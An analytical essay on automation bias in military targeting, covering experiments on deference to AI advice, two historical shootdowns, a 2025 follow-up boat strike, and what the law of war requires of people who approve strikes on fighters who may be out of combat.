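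*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the full survey behind the civilian sample, in which about 9,000 adults took the aircraft test. They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, people least familiar with AI changed their answers 19% of the time. The rate rose to 29% among the moderately familiar and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

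If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make an approver more likely to defer to a label. But their measure counts every changed answer, for better or worse, so people moderately familiar with AI may have accepted more wrong advice, more right advice or both. The curve is a reason to test approvers after training rather than assume that any training helps.

### Random advice in a simulated drone war

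People deferred to the machine much more often in an experiment that framed the decision as one about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight greyscale pictures in quick succession, each for 650 milliseconds. Each picture had a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

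The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their initial answers were right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% after the robot disagreed. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes. They never learned which answers were right, so they had no direct way to find out that its advice was worthless.

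The robot's appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, participants who worked with a talking humanoid with gestures and facial expressions reversed 67.9% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 65.1% for those who worked with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. A threat label on a screen is much closer to the text box, so a plain display is not a safeguard by itself.

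These rates are far above the 18.2% and 8.3% in the aircraft test, partly because the studies counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the aircraft figures also include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the adviser. If practice scores are again a fair guide, wrong advice in the aircraft test changed the minds of roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets who had started with the right answer.

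The remaining difference probably comes from the evidence participants had. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol was gone, so they had only a memory of something seen for less than a second. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. An approver who saw the man fall once, on one of several screens, may be in much the same position as these participants, while one who can replay the video is in a better position.

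Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. A similar reluctance might help the man by the ditch if the approver first thinks he is wounded. But the participants were deciding whether people were enemies or civilians, and the man is an enemy whether or not he is wounded. In the classroom exercise Reitz described, military law students were much less ready to regard a wounded man as out of combat when he was an enemy.

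Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. The participants were students and members of the public, not trained operators. The experiments show that random advice can overturn most people's judgments when the evidence is poor, but they don't show how often it would overturn the judgment of a trained approver.

### Advice from people and advice from machines

Advice from a colleague may be as persuasive as advice from software. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, using a five-point scale. They received written advice to minimise total deaths and chose again.

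About half of each group changed their answers after the advice: 20 of the 41 cadets who had worked with the robot and 10 of the 21 who had worked with a person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 ended at their original choice. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from answering the question repeatedly. In the aircraft test, cadets also switched at nearly the same rate for human analysts (6.1%) as for AI (6.5%).

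An approver may therefore drop her doubts after talking to an analyst who has already accepted the label. If the analyst tells her that the man is a confirmed threat, she may take this for a second opinion when the analyst is only repeating the software's label. The cadets' moral dilemma doesn't bear directly on the man by the ditch, because they were weighing some lives against others, whereas Article 41 doesn't let the approver weigh his life against others once she knows that he is out of combat.

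### Seeing the label first

In all of these experiments the participants answered before they saw the advice, which gave them a reason to defend their own answer. An approver usually sees the label first, often as a box already drawn around the man. An approver who starts from the label "armed person" may look for the rifle, find it and stop looking, so the experiments may underestimate the label's influence.

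The effect could also run the other way. A participant who learns that a machine disagrees with her has a clear sign that one of them is wrong, and she may change her mind for that reason alone. An approver who sees the label first has no earlier answer for it to contradict. The experiments measured how advice changes a judgment already made, so they don't directly show how a label shapes an approver's judgment while she is making it.

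Older Canadian research on combat identification aids is closer to the approver's situation. These aids indicate to a soldier who a target is before he decides whether to shoot. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) on a simulated aid. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a bystander or a friend whose transponder is broken.

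The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two groups apart from how willing he is to shoot. The measure of telling them apart is called sensitivity:

sensitivity = *z*(share of enemies shot) − *z*(share of friends shot)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A soldier who shoots 90% of enemies and 20% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2.1, as does one who shoots 98% of enemies and 48% of friends. The two soldiers tell enemies from friends about equally well, but the second needs much less evidence before he fires.

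How much evidence a soldier ought to need depends on who is likely to be in front of him and on what each mistake costs. The evidence should favour "enemy" over "friend" by at least this ratio:

required ratio = (friends ÷ enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

Suppose shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. If there are 20 friends for every 80 enemies, a participant should fire whenever the evidence is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. If friends and enemies are equally common, the evidence must be more than four times as likely to come from an enemy, so a missing reply that is only twice as likely doesn't justify a shot. The researchers could compare a participant's behaviour with the best possible threshold for firing to tell whether he relied on the device too much or too little.

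Participants were poor at estimating how reliable the device was. When they believed it was accurate, they trusted it and so relied on it, which meant a wrong belief could lead them to rely on a bad device or ignore a good one. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it appropriately. In a later experiment, a symbol on the display that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friend from foe.

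That is encouraging, but any reliability figure given to the approver in the farm track case will almost certainly cover only how well the label identifies enemy soldiers. Even if she relies on the label appropriately when deciding whether the man is an enemy soldier, she might rely on it far too much when deciding whether he can still fight.

A very accurate label may make this confusion worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An approver who has accepted 200 correct identifications in a row has good reason to trust the next one. She may stop looking at the man, although the earlier labels gave no evidence of his present condition.

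False alarms could have the opposite effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied software that finds mines in sonar images. They explain that designers set such systems to flag doubtful objects to avoid missing a mine, and that frequent false alarms may reduce users' trust. This distrust protects a wounded soldier only by accident, because an approver who has seen too many farmers labelled as soldiers starts checking for farmers rather than for wounds.

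### Expecting an enemy

Expectations can also lead people to misjudge a target when no software is involved. Bryant reports an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. Before some sets of encounters, they received instructions to expect a threat. In those sets they reported more enemies but were not significantly better at recognising real ones. They also misidentified slightly more friendly and neutral soldiers as hostile, though this effect was statistically marginal.

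A threat label creates a similar expectation about one particular person. The approver on the farm track sees a box around one man and reads that he is a threat, rather than hearing only that there may be enemies in the district.

Another experiment in the same project varied how reliably appearance separated friends from enemies. Participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally belonged to the enemy. A fighter who is out of combat presents an extreme version of this problem. He has the enemy's uniform and equipment, and often a weapon beside him. All the cues that an experienced soldier has learned to look for mark him as a target, and the only evidence against this may be the position of his body.

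### Time pressure, workload and rare cases

Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. In their own data, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. But those rounds allowed three seconds less, obscured more of the picture and always came after the easier ones. The increase could be due to the shorter time limit, the obscured picture or tiredness.

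The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that army aviators complied more with automation when their mental workload was higher. Their self-reported trust in automation was not enough to predict whether they would use it. An approver may sincerely say she is sceptical of labels and still accept them when she is busy.

Workload and time pressure are different. Someone can be overloaded while watching four screens with no deadline, or have only ten seconds to answer one easy question. A test of how time pressure affects approvers would show some people a video for 20 seconds and others the same video, with the same label, for five minutes. It would also separate two ways haste can cause errors, because people with 20 seconds might follow the label more or might not see the man's hands.

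There is better evidence that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but the participants had learned that they would seldom find one and gave up sooner.

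If 5% of labelled fighters are out of combat, an approver who accepts every label will be right about their condition 95% of the time. She could easily develop the habit that made Wolfe's participants miss the tools. Her task is somewhat different, since the software has already shown her where to look and she only has to examine one man. Later research found that people missed far fewer rare items when they could correct their previous answer. Some of the misses were therefore hasty responses rather than failures to see, and an approver can correct a hasty response only until the weapon hits.

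The habit is most dangerous after a first strike, when the share of fighters who are out of combat could jump, for example, from 5% to 40% within a minute. An approver who has spent the morning reviewing active fighters may keep working at her usual pace.

### The British Tornado and the Iranian airliner

Official investigations of two shootdowns show how crews handled automated information in real operations. In both cases, the crews had to identify an aircraft while they believed they were about to come under attack.

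In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query to the aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The operators had about one minute to decide, and they accepted the label and fired.

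The missing reply seemed to confirm the label, but it was weak evidence, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will answer. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe this and another Patriot accident that year, which together killed three people, as a chain of human and machine failures. They say an automated error started the chain and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. When a crew does what its organisation has taught it to do, its bias isn't purely personal, and telling individual operators to be more sceptical would have left the training unchanged.

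In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. According to the US Navy's investigation, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

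Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's account supports the narrower claim that the system held correct data, which people misread or misreported under stress. There is little evidence that anyone saw the system identify the aircraft as an airliner and decided to overrule it. The false label came from a person, and colleagues who were expecting an attack reinforced it.

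| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system provided | A wrong classification as a missile | Correct data on altitude and transponder code |
| What the crew did | Accepted the classification | Misread or misreported the data |
| Time to decide | About one minute | About three minutes and 40 seconds |
| People killed | 2 | 290 |

The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four times as long to decide as the Patriot operators. That was enough time for the most important check, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have taken a few seconds. His crew needed to look again at what their own system was showing, while the Patriot crew needed information from outside their system, such as a better picture of friendly air traffic, and had little time to get it.

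The approver on the farm track may accept a label that is wrong about the man's condition, as the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label, or overlook something that her own video shows, as happened on the Vincennes. Unlike both crews, she is usually in no danger, so she has less excuse for not checking.

### When the alternatives never reach the approver

Automation bias can't explain a wrongful approval if the approver never had any evidence against the label. The colleague at the second command post has only a still image and two buttons, so he could approve the strike without being biased.

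Software can remove alternatives before a case reaches the person who decides on the strike. The classifier might score "armed person" at 0.55 and "injured person" at 0.40, while the screen shows only the higher score. The program may merge two conflicting reports into one entry. It may also offer a choice of weapons but no option to keep watching, so that rejecting the strike looks like losing the target. If the person then approves the strike, an investigator could easily record that a human followed the machine's advice and blame automation bias.

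Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice from automation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Their experiment could measure only errors of commission. An approver who misses a surrender because no warning appeared has made an error of omission if the surrender was visible on her screen. If it wasn't visible, the error lies with whoever decided what the screen would show. The paper similarly argues that if a command instructs staff in its procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the command and not from the operator's psychology.

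Researchers could separate these causes by showing the same wounded fighters, mixed in with active ones, to three groups of trained approvers. One group would see the full video without a label, another the full video with a threat label, and the third a still image with the label. Suppose the groups rejected 70%, 50% and 15% of the strikes on the wounded. Adding the label would then have lowered the rejection rate by 20 percentage points, and replacing the video with a still image would have lowered it by another 35. The first group would have approved the other 30% of the strikes because they failed to recognise that the fighters were wounded, even with the full video and no label.

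The results could easily differ. If the second group did as badly as the third, better video would not help approvers who had already accepted the label. If the first group rejected only 20%, the main problem would be that people fail to recognise wounded fighters from the air, rather than the label or the display.

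## What can change between approval and impact

Even an approver who overrules every wrong label judges each fighter only at the moment of approval. Suppose she watches the farm track at noon, sees three healthy soldiers with rifles and correctly approves a strike. The drone crew fires eight minutes later. By then, one soldier has put down his rifle and raised his hands, and a mortar has badly wounded another, so the law now forbids the crew to attack either man.

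Before the crew fires, anyone with authority can stop the strike by telling them not to. After that, it depends on the weapon.

### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it is under special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The customary rule, as the ICRC summarises it, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. The treaty provision does not include that qualifier, but the difference matters little for a shell in flight because nobody can call it back.

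None of the three grounds expressly covers a fighter who is out of combat. "Special protection" usually refers to places such as hospitals, and Article 57 belongs to the part of the Protocol that protects civilians. However, Article 41 separately forbids attacking such a fighter, and the ban still applies while a crew is steering a missile towards him. A lawyer could also argue that the first ground covers a wounded soldier because he is no longer a military objective, but the approver doesn't need that argument.

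Article 57(2)(b) applies only if the problem becomes apparent, so a crew that looked away after firing might claim that it never did. But Article 41 also covers a fighter whom the crew should have recognised as out of combat. The ICRC adds that attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A commander's advance instructions are not enough on their own.

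The Red Cross commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, is more explicit. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* quotes its guidance that attackers must be ready to "suspend or cease an attack at any moment" if an injured or shipwrecked combatant stops fighting. The commentary bases this duty on what attackers are able to do. They must watch each person on a small vessel with few people aboard because they are able to. The same reasoning would apply to three men under a circling drone, although the passage concerns naval operations.

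If the crew attacks two of the soldiers while the third is out of combat, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to him. The crew might use a smaller weapon or wait for the others to move away from him.

### Shells, guided missiles and drones that lose their link

An artillery shell typically flies for about 20 to 90 seconds, depending on the range and the angle of the gun, and the crew can't stop it once they have fired. If a soldier raises his hands 10 seconds into the flight, an observer watching through a drone may see him clearly, but she can only order the crew to stop firing more shells. In a barrage that lasts several minutes, that order could still save him.

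Many missiles and bombs that fly to fixed coordinates have the same limitation, and some are in flight for much longer. A cruise missile travelling at 880 km/h takes about 68 minutes to cover 1,000 km, during which a whole garrison could surrender. Some newer cruise missiles can receive a new destination by satellite, but someone must still be watching the garrison and be able to reach the missile's controllers.

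A crew with a live video link can still divert a guided missile after launch. If the missile is laser-guided, the crew keeps a laser spot on the target and can move the spot to empty ground. A Hellfire missile takes roughly half a minute to travel 8 km, and less from closer range. Brandon Bryant, a former US drone operator, described a 16-second flight to the German magazine Der Spiegel in 2012. He said he saw nobody on the ground with seven seconds left, when he could still have diverted the missile. With three seconds left, a child walked around the corner of the building. It was too late to divert the missile by then, and it would also have been too late to spare a fighter who raised his hands at that point.

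The crew of a circling drone sees much the same picture throughout its missile's flight. When the camera is in the munition itself, as in many small attack drones, the picture improves as the munition approaches, but the operator has less time to act. If she can make out a man's hands only within 150 metres, then at 100 km/h she has about five seconds to see them, understand what they mean and turn the drone away. The manufacturer of the American Switchblade advertises a "wave-off" function for this purpose, but it helps only if the operator can decide in time.

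With some attack drones, the operator selects a target on the video, software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if jamming or low altitude cuts the signal. Makers of such systems for the war in Ukraine have advertised locking on from about 500 metres, which a drone at 100 km/h covers in 18 seconds. The operator can stop the drone only until the link fails, and she can't know in advance when that will be. After that, she can see only the last frame received before the picture broke up. The tracking software follows a person's shape or movement, so it may follow him just as well if he falls.

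Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon isn't autonomous just because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism if nobody can monitor and deactivate them, but this proposal doesn't cover a drone that only finishes an attack on the target its operator chose. If the drone loses the chosen soldier behind a hedge and selects another, it becomes an autonomous weapon under the same definition.

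There is a reasonable argument for using a drone that finishes its attack by itself, because the fighter is without human supervision for perhaps 18 seconds, while with an artillery shell it may be a minute or more. The drone's operator can also watch him until the link fails. If an army gave up such drones because of this gap and used more artillery, people who surrender at the last moment would be no better protected. The argument is weaker if the army also has a weapon with a more reliable link. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to choose a weapon that a person can stop, if this is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. Applying that rule to fighters who are out of combat would extend the ICRC's argument, but the *Law of War Manual* partly supports this by requiring precautions for them too.

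Designers could also program the drone to turn away when its link fails. That would protect anyone who surrendered in the last seconds, but the enemy could then defeat every attack by jamming the signal, which is the problem the locking software is meant to solve.

### How the length of the interval affects the risk

The chance that a fighter's condition changes grows with the time between approval and impact. In the simplest model, a fighter who is still in combat has a constant chance *h* per minute of ceasing to be. If we divide *t* minutes into many short steps, the chance that nothing changes in any of them approaches exp(−*ht*). Therefore:

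chance of a change within *t* minutes = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

With an invented *h* of 0.02, the chance that an approval has become wrong is about 1% after 30 seconds and 18% after 10 minutes. If nobody looks at the fighter after approval, a faster cycle is therefore much safer for him. People who worry only about haste tend to overlook this advantage of fast targeting.

The comparison changes if someone keeps watching and can stop the weapon. Suppose she can stop it until five seconds before impact. If she needs 10 seconds to recognise that a fighter is out of combat, she catches every change except those in the last 15 seconds. Ten seconds might be realistic when a fighter raises his hands. She could need two minutes to judge a man who collapses and lies still, and would then miss any change in the last two minutes and five seconds.

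| Time from approval to impact | Chance of a change, and of a wrongful strike if nobody watches | Chance of a wrongful strike if the watcher needs 10 seconds | Chance of a wrongful strike if the watcher needs 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 18.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

When the signals are obvious, watching makes the 10-minute interval between approval and impact about as safe as the 30-second one. The watcher catches none of the changes if the man is motionless, but the shorter interval still produces fewer wrongful strikes.

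These figures assume that the approval was correct, so they leave out the other benefit of a longer interval, which is time to correct a mistaken approval. Suppose 5% of the fighters were already out of combat at approval and the approver missed all of them. If recognition takes two minutes, a 30-second interval gives her no chance to correct those mistakes, and about 6% of strikes hit someone who is out of combat. With 10 minutes of watching, she corrects all the original mistakes and the share falls to about 3.3%, so the longer interval is better in this case. Which interval protects more people therefore depends on how many mistakes the approver made at the start and whether anyone keeps watching.

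A constant *h* is also unrealistic. A soldier asleep in a bunker is unlikely to surrender in the next minute, but one who has just noticed a drone might. The rate rises most sharply when the first weapon hits.

### Striking again after a first hit

After a first strike, the labels on the screen may stay the same even if more than a third of the people labelled are now out of combat, as in the earlier invented example. An approver who treats a second missile as completing the first strike is relying on a judgement made before anyone was hurt.

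If her approval was worded as an attack on a truck, the crew may think they still have to destroy its burning remains, even though the driver is lying beside it. The truck may still be a lawful target, such as when it carries ammunition that the enemy could recover. But someone has to decide whether destroying it now justifies the harm to the driver, a question that didn't arise when she approved the first strike.

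A crew may have good reasons to fire again quickly. The first missile may have missed, a survivor may be aiming at nearby troops, or an unhurt fighter may escape while the crew waits for smoke to clear. But waiting can also let the crew learn who is wounded, and when no friendly troops are in danger, that will usually be worth more than a few seconds' advantage.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

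The best-documented recent case of a follow-up strike began on 2 September 2025, when US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying cocaine. The first strike killed nine of the 11 people aboard and left two men holding on to the capsized wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, later ordered a second strike that killed them. Time was not the main problem in this case, and no automated threat label is known to have played a part.

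Bradley and his command centre discussed what to do for 41 minutes, according to a US official cited in *Survivors clinging to capsized boat didn’t radio for backup* (Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky). The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) gives a similar figure. Senator Tom Cotton, who defended the strike after seeing the video, spoke of only "several minutes" between the first and second attacks, according to the Little Apple Post (2025). If the longer figures are right, the command had more than 120 times the 20 seconds that one analyst in Gaza reportedly spent on a target. It also had a military lawyer on duty, who judged that a second strike would be lawful, and zoomed-in video of the two men. Bradley told lawmakers that nobody in the room objected, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse,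 2025).

Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat* reports that the White House said Bradley acted within his authority and the law to ensure "the boat was destroyed" and to eliminate a threat. The White House also called the strike self-defence. In remarks that PBS broadcast, Defense Secretary Hegseth called it the correct decision. He said he had moved on to another meeting after the first strike and had not personally seen survivors through the fire and smoke.

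Bradley told lawmakers that part of the boat was still afloat, apparently because of the cocaine inside, and that the survivors could have drifted to safety and resumed trafficking. According to The Independent, he said he was targeting the boat and its drugs, not the people. Defence officials had earlier claimed the men seemed to be radioing for help, but Bradley acknowledged that they didn't appear to have a radio.

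Lawmakers who watched the same video disagreed about what the men were doing. Cotton saw them trying to turn the boat over "so they could stay in the fight", while the Democrat Jim Himes saw an attack on shipwrecked sailors. A source describing the footage told Reuters that the men tried to flip the boat and couldn't, according to TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*. As with Reitz's students and the wounded infantryman, the lawmakers agreed on most of the visible facts but disagreed about the men's status.

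The men also waved. Turse reports that Admiral Bradley did not perceive the waving as a "two-arm surrender", according to a US official familiar with his thinking. But if the law of war applied, the men didn't have to surrender to be protected, because shipwreck is a separate ground for protection. The *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

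Just Security also rejects the argument that the men might have returned to trafficking, since almost any shipwrecked person might be rescued and fight again. In 1945, a British military court tried a similar case, in which a German submarine crew had killed survivors of the Greek ship *Peleus* in the water. The court rejected the argument that the survivors could be attacked because they might signal to others, and sentenced the submarine's commander to death. The argument about targeting the drugs is harder to dismiss in principle, because the law allows some incidental harm in an attack on a lawful target. But it depends on the cocaine being a lawful military target, which Just Security disputes, and it leaves open the question of precautions. The command could have dropped a life raft and waited for the men to get away from the wreck.

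Whether the law of war applied is disputed. The Trump administration claims that the United States is in an armed conflict with 24 organisations in Latin America. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* argues that no such conflict existed, because the cartels were not organised armed groups in the legal sense and there was no fighting between them and the United States. Human rights law, which restricts killing more tightly, would then apply, and the men would not have been fighters. On this view, the second strike was an unlawful killing but not a war crime.

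Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, reached a similar conclusion about the whole campaign in September 2026. He called the strikes "serial extrajudicial killings", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026) reported that Hegseth still defended the campaign in November, by which time it had killed at least 240 people.

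The case is therefore not an agreed example of an attack on fighters who were out of combat. It is still evidence about human review, because the officials claimed to be applying the law of war. They had most of what an overloaded approver lacks, including time, a clear picture and legal advice, and as far as is known, they had no automated label marking the men as a threat. If the critics are right about the law, the error came from the test the officials applied to what they saw.

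US forces have treated survivors of some later strikes differently. In one case, rescuers recovered two people. After a June 2026 strike left six survivors, the military said it had notified the Coast Guard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026).

The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the campaign followed the military's targeting procedure, but not whether it was legal. Separately, the regional command paused its strikes in late June, partly to evaluate its procedures, and resumed them in August with new guidance. According to The Daily Beast, the stated aim was to "enhance positive identification" of vessels before an attack. Better identification might prevent an attack on a fishing boat, but it would not help a commander decide what to do about two men in the water after the first missile has hit.

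## What the rules ask of the person who approves

The law of war requires more than positive identification before an attack. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. One provision that can forbid it is Article 41, which protects fighters who are out of combat. So the approver in the farm track case has to check both whether the man by the ditch is an enemy soldier and whether he is out of combat.

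If there are no civilians near the track, a lawyer could argue that Article 57 doesn't apply, but the approver would still have to look at the man to comply with Article 41.

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry these duties. Most states now take a broader view. The British military manual extends the duties to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", as long as the soldier has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. Even the approver who has only a still image and two buttons has some discretion, because one of the buttons rejects the strike.

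### Four parts of a check

The Protocol doesn't list the steps of verification. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Exeter law professor Sari (2026) finds four steps in its text, its drafting history and military manuals: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one that was checked. His examples are mostly radars and vehicles, so applying the steps to a wounded soldier goes further than he does.

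An approver who has only a label gathers no information herself. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them. While the drone circles over the farm track, its live video is available to the command, whether or not the approver's screen shows it. She should ask for the video if she can, and if her post gives her no way to ask, the fault lies mainly with whoever set it up.

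To assess a label's reliability, the approver needs to know how often similar labels are right, and what they are right about. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information first among feasible precautions. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. A label and the frame from which the software produced it amount to one type. The approver would also need to know when the software last scored the man and whether anyone has tested it on wounded soldiers, neither of which he can learn from a score of 0.92.

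The label helps answer half of the legal question, because it is evidence that the man is an enemy soldier. For some weapons, one measurement can answer nearly the whole question. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives onto radars whose signals match its library. According to the manufacturer, it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The signal shows what the radar is and that it is working at that moment. A soldier's uniform and rifle stay the same when he is wounded, so they can't show whether he is out of combat.

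A label is most useful for confirming which person the crew is about to hit, because a box that follows a man through live video marks him clearly. But if the software loses him behind a hedge, someone has to identify him again, as the Norwegian manual requires.

No one person has to do all of this. Sari shows that NATO's procedures spread verification across many stages. The approver can reasonably rely on an analyst who spent a week establishing that a unit belongs to the enemy, but she can't rely on that analyst for the man's condition, because the man was unhurt when the analyst wrote the file. The person who last sees him before the crew fires has to gather and assess the evidence of his condition herself, or ask someone who is watching.

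### How sure the approver has to be

States set different thresholds for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even when the doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States asks for an honest belief held in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the harm an error would cause.

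An approver could meet some of these thresholds without looking at any of the fighters. In the earlier invented example, about 61% of the fighters labelled after a first strike were still active and the rest were out of combat, so each was more likely than not to be a lawful target. With a base rate of 5%, each labelled fighter would have about a 95% chance of being a lawful target before the approver looked, which many people would call reasonable certainty.

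The states that wrote these thresholds were mainly thinking about civilians and probably didn't have this use in mind. The words "everything feasible" also count against it. If looking again has no drawback and could show that this particular man is wounded, the approver has to do it, however favourable the average is.

### What "feasible" means

The Red Cross proposed, as one option, that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military. Britain objected that this obligation would be absolute and unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do what is feasible. Attackers must therefore make the effort to check, but an honest mistake after a proper check doesn't breach the duty.

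States generally define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much danger their troops would face in gathering more. In the farm track case, all three factors support taking another look, since the drone is already overhead and nobody has to leave the command post.

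Courts then ask what a reasonable attacker could have believed. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, the appeals judges said this depends on the attacker's circumstances and the information available, not on what investigators learned later. But the belief needs some support. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on a claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, because the judges found no credible intelligence to support it.

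An approver who says "the software marked him as a threat" has better evidence than that label about who the man is. If the label doesn't cover wounds or surrender, it gives her no evidence about his condition.

### When the attacker chose the pace

A commander could argue that an approver who had two minutes did everything feasible in those two minutes. This argument has some merit, because feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time and speed can have a military purpose. If the three soldiers are about to reach a mortar and shell a platoon, watching for another five minutes could lead to deaths, and the law may require only a short look.

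Suppose that the targets threaten nobody, and the approver has two minutes because headquarters wants to clear its list by evening. The commander created this shortage of time. If it were a sufficient excuse, an attacker could avoid almost all of the duty under Article 57 by speeding up. Article 57 also binds the people who plan an attack, and they may have had days to decide how many labels to send to how many approvers.

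A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. Its reasoning about identification applies at least as well to checking whether a fighter is out of combat. An army that buys software to produce 120 labels an hour but employs only enough people to check 48 has not designed an effective system.

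Some deadlines that an attacker sets for himself should be taken into account. At the start of a war, for example, a fast campaign may destroy missile launchers before their crews can move or fire them. But the commander needs a reason for haste that fits each target, and the reason for striking a launcher quickly may not apply to three riflemen on the same list.

A good reason for haste excuses the approver for not checking further, but it doesn't give her grounds to believe that the man is a lawful target. The Red Cross's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol treated a complete lack of information about a military objective as a bar to attack. If she has some reason to think the man may be out of combat and no time to learn anything about his condition, she can still reject the strike, which takes about a second.

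### American, British and NATO wording

The policies say much less about the approver than the law does.

| Policy | Wording | What an approver could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Some judgment, in an amount that depends on the situation |
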